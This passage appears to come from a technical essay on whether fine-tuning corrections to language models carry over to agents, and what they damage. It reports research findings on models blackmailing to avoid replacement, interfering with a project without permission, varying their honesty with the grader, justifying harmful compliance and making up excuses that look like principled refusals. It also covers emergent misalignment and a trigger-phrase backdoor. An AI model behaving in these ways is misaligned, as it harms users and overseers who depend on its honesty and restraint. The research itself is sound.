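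Suppose a model misbehaves 20 per cent of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and the developer's tests cover three of them. Training that fixes only those three cuts the misbehaviour rate in the tests to zero, but the average over all 100 falls only to 19.4 per cent. The developer is now worse informed, because the tests no longer reveal a fault that is still widespread. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers ran into the same problem when they optimised a correction on a single benchmark.

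Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on honeypot scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models also differ from it in other ways, so the comparison between experimental models is clearer evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak. By the same logic, a developer whose model gives the wrong colistin dose can train it on the right one. But if the wrong dose comes from a general habit of guessing, this training would hide the habit without correcting it.

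A good result can also mislead because the model behaves according to what it expects the test to reward. OpenAI trained some models on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and others on documents saying the reverse. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to complete its task. Late in RL training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model might pass a test that seems to reward honesty and still break its promise elsewhere.

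One way to check whether a correction is general is to look for failures in situations that nobody had in mind during training. Lynch and colleagues did this by searching simulated workplaces for new kinds of misconduct. In one simulation, the model worked on a research project it had objected to. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a perfect score on the blackmail test, interfered with the project without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and told the team each time. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs.

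This is consistent with a correction that carried over more to honesty than to restraint, but the evidence is weak. The researchers refined the scenario particularly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also cannot rule out that some models recognised the simulation as a test.

### Teaching principles through documents

Demonstrations show a model what to do in particular cases. Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the principles behind the demonstrations with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model to predict machine-written documents that resemble pre-training text. Their documents included blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories. SDF has the same objective as SFT, but it is not instruction tuning because there is no user request or response to imitate.

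The documents discussed Claude's constitution or portrayed AIs that followed it. After training a base model on them, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of general chats to turn it into an assistant. A large collection that emphasised positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This result is not directly comparable with the advice dataset's 1 per cent, which was an average across three tests and came from a finished Claude Sonnet 4.

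Training on more data helped. An earlier collection of over 300 million tokens had reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. The content of the data also mattered. Adding about 12,000 stories totalling some 30 million tokens reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The stories' narration described how the AI character reached its decisions, set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that these psychological skills matter, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

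They also turned the same documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. This may be because a base model already acquires most of its knowledge from documents. Training it to state unfamiliar facts in a chat may teach it to make things up when someone asks about that subject. Ghosh and colleagues found a related problem with instruction tuning, where models borrowed wrong facts from similar training examples.

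Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open questions and on the blackmail test, so they had apparently learned more than how to recite it. But they answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, which suggests that they did not fully identify with the character in the documents. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered the two questions differently.

### What happened during reinforcement learning

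SFT and SDF usually come before RL, which could undo their effects. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only general SFT. The other three were trained on constitutional documents, and then each had a different kind of SFT, either general, on harmless behaviour, or on questions about the model's values. All four then went through the same RL on harmlessness.

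The versions that had started with documents or better chats kept their advantage through RL, which added to the earlier improvements. The experiment did not include the long RL on coding and mathematics that a commercial model also receives. Anthropic has used these techniques in every released model since Opus 4.5, so their combined effect evidently survives full training, but that does not show how much each technique contributes.

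A separate experiment changed the RL itself. In the original environments, a user made a harmful request, usually with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept these requests but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a person was always in the conversation. Even so, its results on the honeypots improved faster. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says that this "substantially reduced" misconduct, but the safer description is the one in the results section, which reports a small but significant improvement in how fast misconduct fell.

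Chat training's failure to carry over to agents may therefore have been due partly to a superficial pattern in its prompts. If no training prompt mentions tools, a model can learn to behave well only when they are absent. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' models ignored new names for the moves because the names had never changed in training.

### Documents first, examples second

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how documents and demonstrations work together. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, describes how a model should behave. Their method, MSM, first trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, then on chats that demonstrate the behaviour.

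Li and colleagues ran a toy experiment using demonstrations that express cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could infer from these that it should prefer affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by a fondness for America. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then gave both copies the same supervised fine-tuning on the cheese demonstrations.

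The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects appeared in the cheese data. Models given the documents but not the cheese examples showed weaker effects. So the documents largely determined which rule the model took from the examples, and the examples strengthened it.

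Similarly, a developer could try to control which rule the model learns from the colistin examples by first training it on documents explaining that it should admit ignorance whenever a guess could do harm.

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges. In the test, the model ran a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The table shows how often two open models from Alibaba took such actions.

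| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT on chats | 5% | 7% |

Training on simple chats can evidently change what an agent does, even when good conduct requires the agent to accept being replaced. The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given result, by a factor of about 40 on Qwen2.5. The real saving is smaller than that, because the comparison leaves out the 41 million tokens of documents, and a machine can write both the documents and the demonstrations.

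MSM's advantage may also shrink with enough demonstrations. Li and colleagues tried between 1,250 and 80,000. At the upper end, Qwen3 trained on demonstrations with written reasoning did about as well as it did with MSM, but both results were close to zero, so the test was too easy to separate them. These scaling results come from a single training run at each size.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons are more useful than detailed rules. They wrote a spec with five rules, a second that also explained the values behind each rule, and a third that was as long as the second but added more specific rules instead of explanations. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, so more detailed rules helped even without explanations. Explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify doing harm, which Qwen2.5 did in 20 per cent of cases with the five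 rules alone, 12 per cent with the extra rules and 2 per cent with the explanations.

The spec targeted the same fault that the test measures, so these results do not show that broad principles prevent unforeseen faults. The order of training also differed between the experiments. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the method normally starts from a base model, but the agent tests used models that were already assistants, to see whether it would improve models like those in use. The method did improve them, so a developer may not have to start again from the base model.

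### Attempts at other companies

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one company's training system, mostly from smaller Claude models, and from tests that cover a finite set of situations. They do not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chats do, and they cannot explain why RL improved the models' recall of it without improving their answers to open questions. Li's project is not very independent of theirs, because it came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and two of the same researchers supervised it.

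Two larger tests elsewhere gave mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt the methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote a list of desirable traits and had a stronger Gemini model generate single exchanges in which users asked for difficult advice. They mixed these exchanges into Gemini 3 Flash's normal SFT data.

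The team then ran four tests that differed from the training. In two, the model worked as an agent, and one of these was a version of the agentic misalignment test. In the third, it played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In the fourth, an auditor pressed it over five turns to violate a trait. SFT on the advice improved the results on all four, with gains ranging from mild to significant. A form of preference tuning did slightly but not consistently better, and the team decided it was not worth the trouble.

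In Google DeepMind's work, training on documents was much less reliable. It improved results on most of the tests but not all, and only after many weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's abilities. The first versions could describe the desired traits but did not show them in conversation.

The team also found that an agent's loss of skill can be mistaken for good conduct. Some models became worse at using tools after training on the team's advice data, which contained no tool use. A model that cannot operate a tool cannot misuse it either, and may make up an excuse that looks like a principled refusal. A developer should therefore check that a corrected agent can still do the legitimate parts of its job.

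OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported a negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice's documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

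On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad ones usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misconduct of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

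| Work | What the documents contained | Training afterwards | Effect on agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | SFT on general chats | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | A spec about self-preservation | SFT on chats that followed the spec | Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's desired traits | SFT including advice chats | Improved in most tests |
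| OpenAI | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly | SFT and RL on reasoning, no safety training | None on average |

OpenAI's failure does not directly contradict the other results, because its documents described choices by fictional AIs rather than principles for the model itself, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed. Li's experiments suggest that documents have much less effect without such demonstrations. But OpenAI's long training on reasoning is closer to what a commercial model goes through than the harmlessness RL in Anthropic's persistence experiment, so the failure is a reason to doubt that documents alone would have a lasting effect.

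The evidence for well-written advice chats is stronger, since training on them changed how agents behaved at two companies. Those chats are ordinary SFT data, so supervised examples can carry conduct from chat to agents. Claude 4's training did not carry over to agents, but most of it was RL from human feedback. RL can also carry conduct to new areas when the training situations are suitable. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits and found improvements beyond the training domains.

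### Predicting where a correction will reach

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how well developers can predict, before training, which behaviours a dataset will change. They trained four open base models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, separately on each of 66 values from Claude's constitution, once by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once by direct preference optimisation (DPO). They measured how each model acted when two values conflicted, and calculated what share of the remaining gap on every other value the training had closed or opened.

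The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted the spillover between them, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order). Comparing the model's internal activations when it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45. No symmetric measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, so most of the pattern remained unexplained.

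Wording therefore predicts spillover between values as poorly as it predicts the similarity *K* between prompts. The situations were not agent tasks, where prediction may be even harder. A developer cannot tell from reading the examples whether a chat correction will hold in the prescription queue, and has to test the model as an agent.

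## What a correction damages or spreads too far

A correction can carry over to the prescription queue and still leave the hospital with a worse model. Training on colistin answers might make the model worse at translating letters, which would be a failure of retention. It might also change the model's conduct on subjects unrelated to medicine, in which case the training would have generalised widely but taught something the developer did not intend. The complaint that generalisation is limited covers neither problem.

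### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn a new task. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as early as 1989. The SFT loss is computed only on the demonstrated responses, so it does not penalise the model for changing its answers to other prompts.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on benchmarks for unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and coding. Because the result depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. With RL, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly moved as the model learned the new task. With SFT, the model improved on the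 new task only by getting worse elsewhere, most sharply after training on mathematics.

They then looked for a measurement that predicts the loss. The best one was KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*₀(*y*) log [*p*₀(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, with *p*₀ the earlier model's probability for each and *p* the trained model's. Suppose the earlier model gives a dose of colistin half the time and declines the other half. If training raises the rate of declining to 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or 0.51, and at 99 per cent it is 1.61. The rise from 90 to 99 per cent adds more than twice as much divergence as the rise from 50 to 90, because the measure grows quickly when a once common answer becomes very rare.

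Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence on prompts from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without a list of everything the model could do before. To study its relationship to forgetting closely, they used a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, then checked how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the parameter change explained at most 58 per cent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

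The digit task also shows how training can change a network more than necessary. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of a 4. A network that often answers "4" and sometimes "8" can become fully correct by dropping its odd answers and keeping the balance between the even ones. Labelling every even digit "0" is just as correct, but learning those labels requires a much larger change. RL tends to find the smaller change because it only reinforces answers the network already gives. SFT on labels calculated to require the smallest change caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities well if its examples require no more change than the task does.

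Most demonstrations teach the model more than the correction requires. If a pharmacist writes a formal paragraph declining to name a dose, the model also learns to be formal, although a plainer refusal in its usual style would have corrected the fault.

### Why the model's own answers do less damage

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models that were already assistants, with up to 8 billion parameters. (This is a different Chen from the one whose AI agents searched for corrections.) They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on the others, which included two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a much larger Llama model, and a program removed the wrong ones. The table gives this loss in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

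| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number game | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
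| Qwen 2.5 7B, number game | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed the differences one at a time. Developers often add a penalty to RL for straying from the original model, but leaving it out made little difference, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler RL method, which does not compare each answer with others to the same question, learned less but forgot about as little in most cases. The remaining difference was RL's use of on-policy data, the model's own answers.

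Shenfeld and colleagues found the same on their chemistry task. In one method, they sampled answers from the current model and trained it only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on fresh on-policy data. This preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. When they instead trained the model on right and wrong answers written by other models, it forgot about as much as with ordinary SFT.

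The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the difference to where the training samples come from. SFT uses target answers, and the model has to assign probability to all of them, including those it would never have given. In RL the model generates the samples itself, so training shifts probability among answers it already gives.

It is not obvious that RL should preserve more old knowledge than SFT. Chen's group simulated both with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT because it moved the whole curve to the new task. When the model had two curves, RL moved one and left the other almost untouched, while SFT took some weight from the old one. The group argues that a real language model resembles the second case because it already has many ways of responding. That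 is plausible, but the simulation only illustrates the idea.

Sampling new answers from the model at the start of each pass over the data let SFT match or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, so the answers don't have to come from the model's very latest version. Sampling them only once, before training, was not enough, because the model soon moves away from the version that generated them. A developer can therefore get much of RL's advantage in retention while still using supervised training.

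The two groups disagree about KL divergence. Chen and colleagues report that its link with forgetting does not always hold in their experiments. The advice to train on the model's own answers is therefore better supported than the explanation of why it works. Neither group tested models of the size that companies deploy.

### Harmless mathematics and harmful requests

Training on harmless examples can also damage a model's good conduct. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the mathematics solutions improved its coding and science, but also made it much more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested this with HEx-PHI, a set of such requests, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4.1 gave the answer the highest harmfulness score. They also used a program to find passages that justified complying, such as a statement that the answer was "for educational purposes".

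| Training | Successful attacks | Responses with a justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics without long reasoning | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| The same mathematics with long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two training sets had the same math questions and final solutions, so the difference must come from the long reasoning. Before training, the model often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, it would start with a warning, justify answering in its reasoning, and then give the harmful details with caveats.

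Ren's group suspects that the model had learned to keep going when an approach fails, and applied this habit to its own refusals. If so, the skill that carried over to coding also weakened them. Across checkpoints of the model trained with long reasoning, attacks succeeded more often as justifications became more common (correlation 0.98). But both were rising during training, and the researchers do not claim that one caused the other. In the model trained without long reasoning, justifications became five times as common while successful attacks hardly increased, so justifications alone are evidently not enough to make attacks succeed.

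These were base models, whose refusals did not come from safety training. A safety-trained assistant might keep its refusals better, or it might have more of them to lose. A developer who trained the hospital's model to calculate doses step by step would have little reason to suspect that its refusals had changed unless someone tested them.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then gave some misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering malicious advice. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a broader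 set, the rate was about 6 per cent. The effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried, and even GPT-4o usually answered normally.

A result like this could have dull explanations. Any fine-tuning on code might disturb a model, or the insecure code itself might be harmful to learn from. The researchers tested these with control datasets:

- **Secure code:** The model did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause.
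- **The same insecure code, requested for a computer security class:** The misalignment almost disappeared, although the assistant's answers were the same as before.
- **Compliance with harmful requests:** The model did more of what harmful users asked but behaved differently on the unrelated questions, so the original effect was not just a loss of refusals.

The most important control is the one in which the user asks for insecure code for a security class. The SFT loss covers only the response, and both datasets contained the same responses. Only the user's stated purpose differed, yet only one dataset made the model malicious. The model must therefore have learned something from how the response related to the request. Giving insecure code to a teacher who asks for it is helpful, but slipping it to someone who trusts the assistant is a betrayal, and a model trained to betray users in one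 way may become more likely to betray them in others.

The original model would probably have given a teacher insecure code anyway, so those examples may have changed the model less because their error, *p* − *t*, was small. The control rules out the code as a sufficient cause, but it does not fully separate the effect of the assistant's apparent intent from the effect of the amount of training needed.

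Research at OpenAI supports the explanation based on intent. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers split the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They compared these features before and after the harmful training. One that had become much more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. The training seems to have made a type of character that the model had learned in pre-training more prominent, much as Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs did in the opposite direction.

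The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with incorrect advice in other fields, including health. This makes errors in machine-written training data more worrying. If a model drafts the hospital's demonstrations and gets many of the doses wrong, the danger extends beyond those doses.

The change was easy to reverse. The researchers fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, and its measured misalignment fell to zero after 30 training steps, or 120 examples. The effects of good examples evidently spread as readily as those of bad ones here, since training on code repaired answers about other subjects. But a developer has to know that the model needs repairing. In another of Betley's experiments, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned when the prompt included the trigger and otherwise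 behaved normally, so ordinary tests would not have found the fault.

These experiments show that what a model learns from examples sometimes stays close to them but can also spread well beyond them. Training on six thousand pieces of code changed a model's answers about whether AI should rule people. Developers have difficulty predicting how far the effects of training will spread.

### Remedies and their costs

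The oldest remedy is to mix examples of the behaviour worth keeping into the training data. The developer needs such examples, but someone who builds on another company's open model rarely has its original data. The model's own earlier answers can be used instead, and they made up half of the training set that Chua and colleagues used against sycophancy. Mixing in examples weakens the correction, as with Zhang and colleagues' Llama model, or makes it take longer.

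A second remedy is to make smaller updates, by lowering the learning rate or by training only a small set of added parameters, as LoRA does. Ghosh and colleagues found that the outputs of larger models changed less, whether they used LoRA or trained all the parameters, so the damage may be milder in large commercial models. With smaller updates, however, the model may not learn enough. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, SFT caused less forgetting but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after five times as many passes over the data.

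The third remedy limits how far the outputs can drift. Developers can add a penalty for KL divergence from the earlier model, and Yu and colleagues list methods that cut off updates once the divergence passes a threshold. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, propose a more gradual approach called Anchored Learning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the usual way and freeze it.
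2. Go back to the original model.
3. At each position in the training answers, set a target halfway between the logits of the current model and those of the frozen copy.
4. Train the current model towards these targets, in their standard setting for five passes over the data.
5. Calculate new targets and repeat, for five rounds in all.

Suppose the original model declines to name a dose 10 per cent of the time and the frozen copy 90 per cent. In log-odds, these are −2.2 and +2.2, so the first target is their midpoint, 0, or 50 per cent. If the model reaches each target, the next two are 75 and 84 per cent.

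The group tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a set of medical calculations, a task similar to working out doses. The last column of the table is the average of the six scores they report for knowledge, coding and arithmetic.

| Training | Medical calculations | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.3% | 57.1% |
| Plain SFT | 57.4% | 2.6% |
| SFT at a tenth of the learning rate | 54.4% | 47.8% |
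| SFT with a penalty for KL divergence | 35.6% | 9.2% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 14.5% | 44.3% |
| SFT on the model's own answers, sampled once | 21.6% | 52.7% |
| SFT on the model's own answers, sampled repeatedly | 29.0% | 51.5% |
| Anchored Learning | 56.3% | 51.1% |

Anchored Learning gave the best combination, but lowering the learning rate produced nearly all of the same improvement over plain SFT without extra computation. Anchored Learning takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as plain SFT. The paper's abstract reports a loss of other abilities of under 5 per cent on this task and a mathematics task, but this model lost six percentage points on the medical task.

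It is a little puzzling that the method works. If each round reached its target exactly, five rounds would close 31/32 of the gap to the frozen copy, which had forgotten almost everything else. On the training prompts, the final model should then be nearly as far from the original as the copy was, and by Shenfeld's account it should have forgotten nearly as much. Either the rounds fell well short of their targets, or forgetting depends on the route the model takes as well as the distance it moves.

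Plain SFT's collapse to 2.6 per cent may not mean that the abilities were gone. In one example from a related experiment, a model trained slowly on mathematics exercises had to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77. The original model found 77 + 56 − 55. The trained model defined variables in the style of its exercises and claimed that (55 + 56) × 77 was 78. It may still have been able to do the sum but started in the wrong way. Earlier research cited by Chen's group found that a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt can restore abilities that seem forgotten.

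A fourth remedy is to train the model on its own answers, but the table shows that this fails when too few of them are correct. The untrained model got only 13 per cent of the medical calculations right. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weakens training on answers the model rarely gives, did even worse. In Chen's experiments, by contrast, the models could already do much of what they were being trained to do. Yu and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model keeps its own correct answers and, when it has none, rewrites a reference answer in its own style. Someone still has to supply the reference answers, and the rewritten versions have to be checked.

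Many corrections to a model's behaviour call for a response it can already give, so its own answers are a good source of training data. A model that invents colistin doses may sometimes decline to give one, for example, and the developer can collect those refusals.

### The next correction

A deployed model receives many corrections, and each can weaken the ones before it. Wang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, then medical calculations, then instruction following. The table shows its accuracy on the first two tasks after each stage.

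| After training on | Lower learning rate: mathematics | Lower learning rate: medical | Anchored Learning: mathematics | Anchored Learning: medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 93.0% | 10.0% | 93.6% | 7.3% |
| Medical calculations | 62.2% | 50.5% | 88.4% | 51.2% |
| Instruction following | 33.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 29.7% |

The two methods differ much more here than after one round of training. Even so, Anchored Learning lost over two fifths of the medical accuracy at the last stage. If the hospital's corrections behaved the same way, a developer who fixed the colistin fault and later corrected flattery might find the model inventing doses again. However, these experiments tested skills, and nobody in these studies ran the same sequence with corrections to a model's conduct.

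Developers therefore need to test each update for its effects on earlier corrections and on behaviour that the new examples never mention. Detecting rare faults takes many replies. If a model says something malicious in 1 per cent of its replies to a certain kind of question, a test of 100 replies has a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300 replies for every kind of question, and a person or a model has to read them.

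The tests also lengthen the data update cycle because each batch has more ways to fail. Suppose that a developer adds 50 tests of unrelated behaviour, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing an otherwise good batch, through real damage or bad luck. The batch then has only a 61 per cent chance of passing all of them. If the developer returns to the specification after every failure, the stages between detection and release take about 1.7 times as long on average, not counting the time to run the tests.
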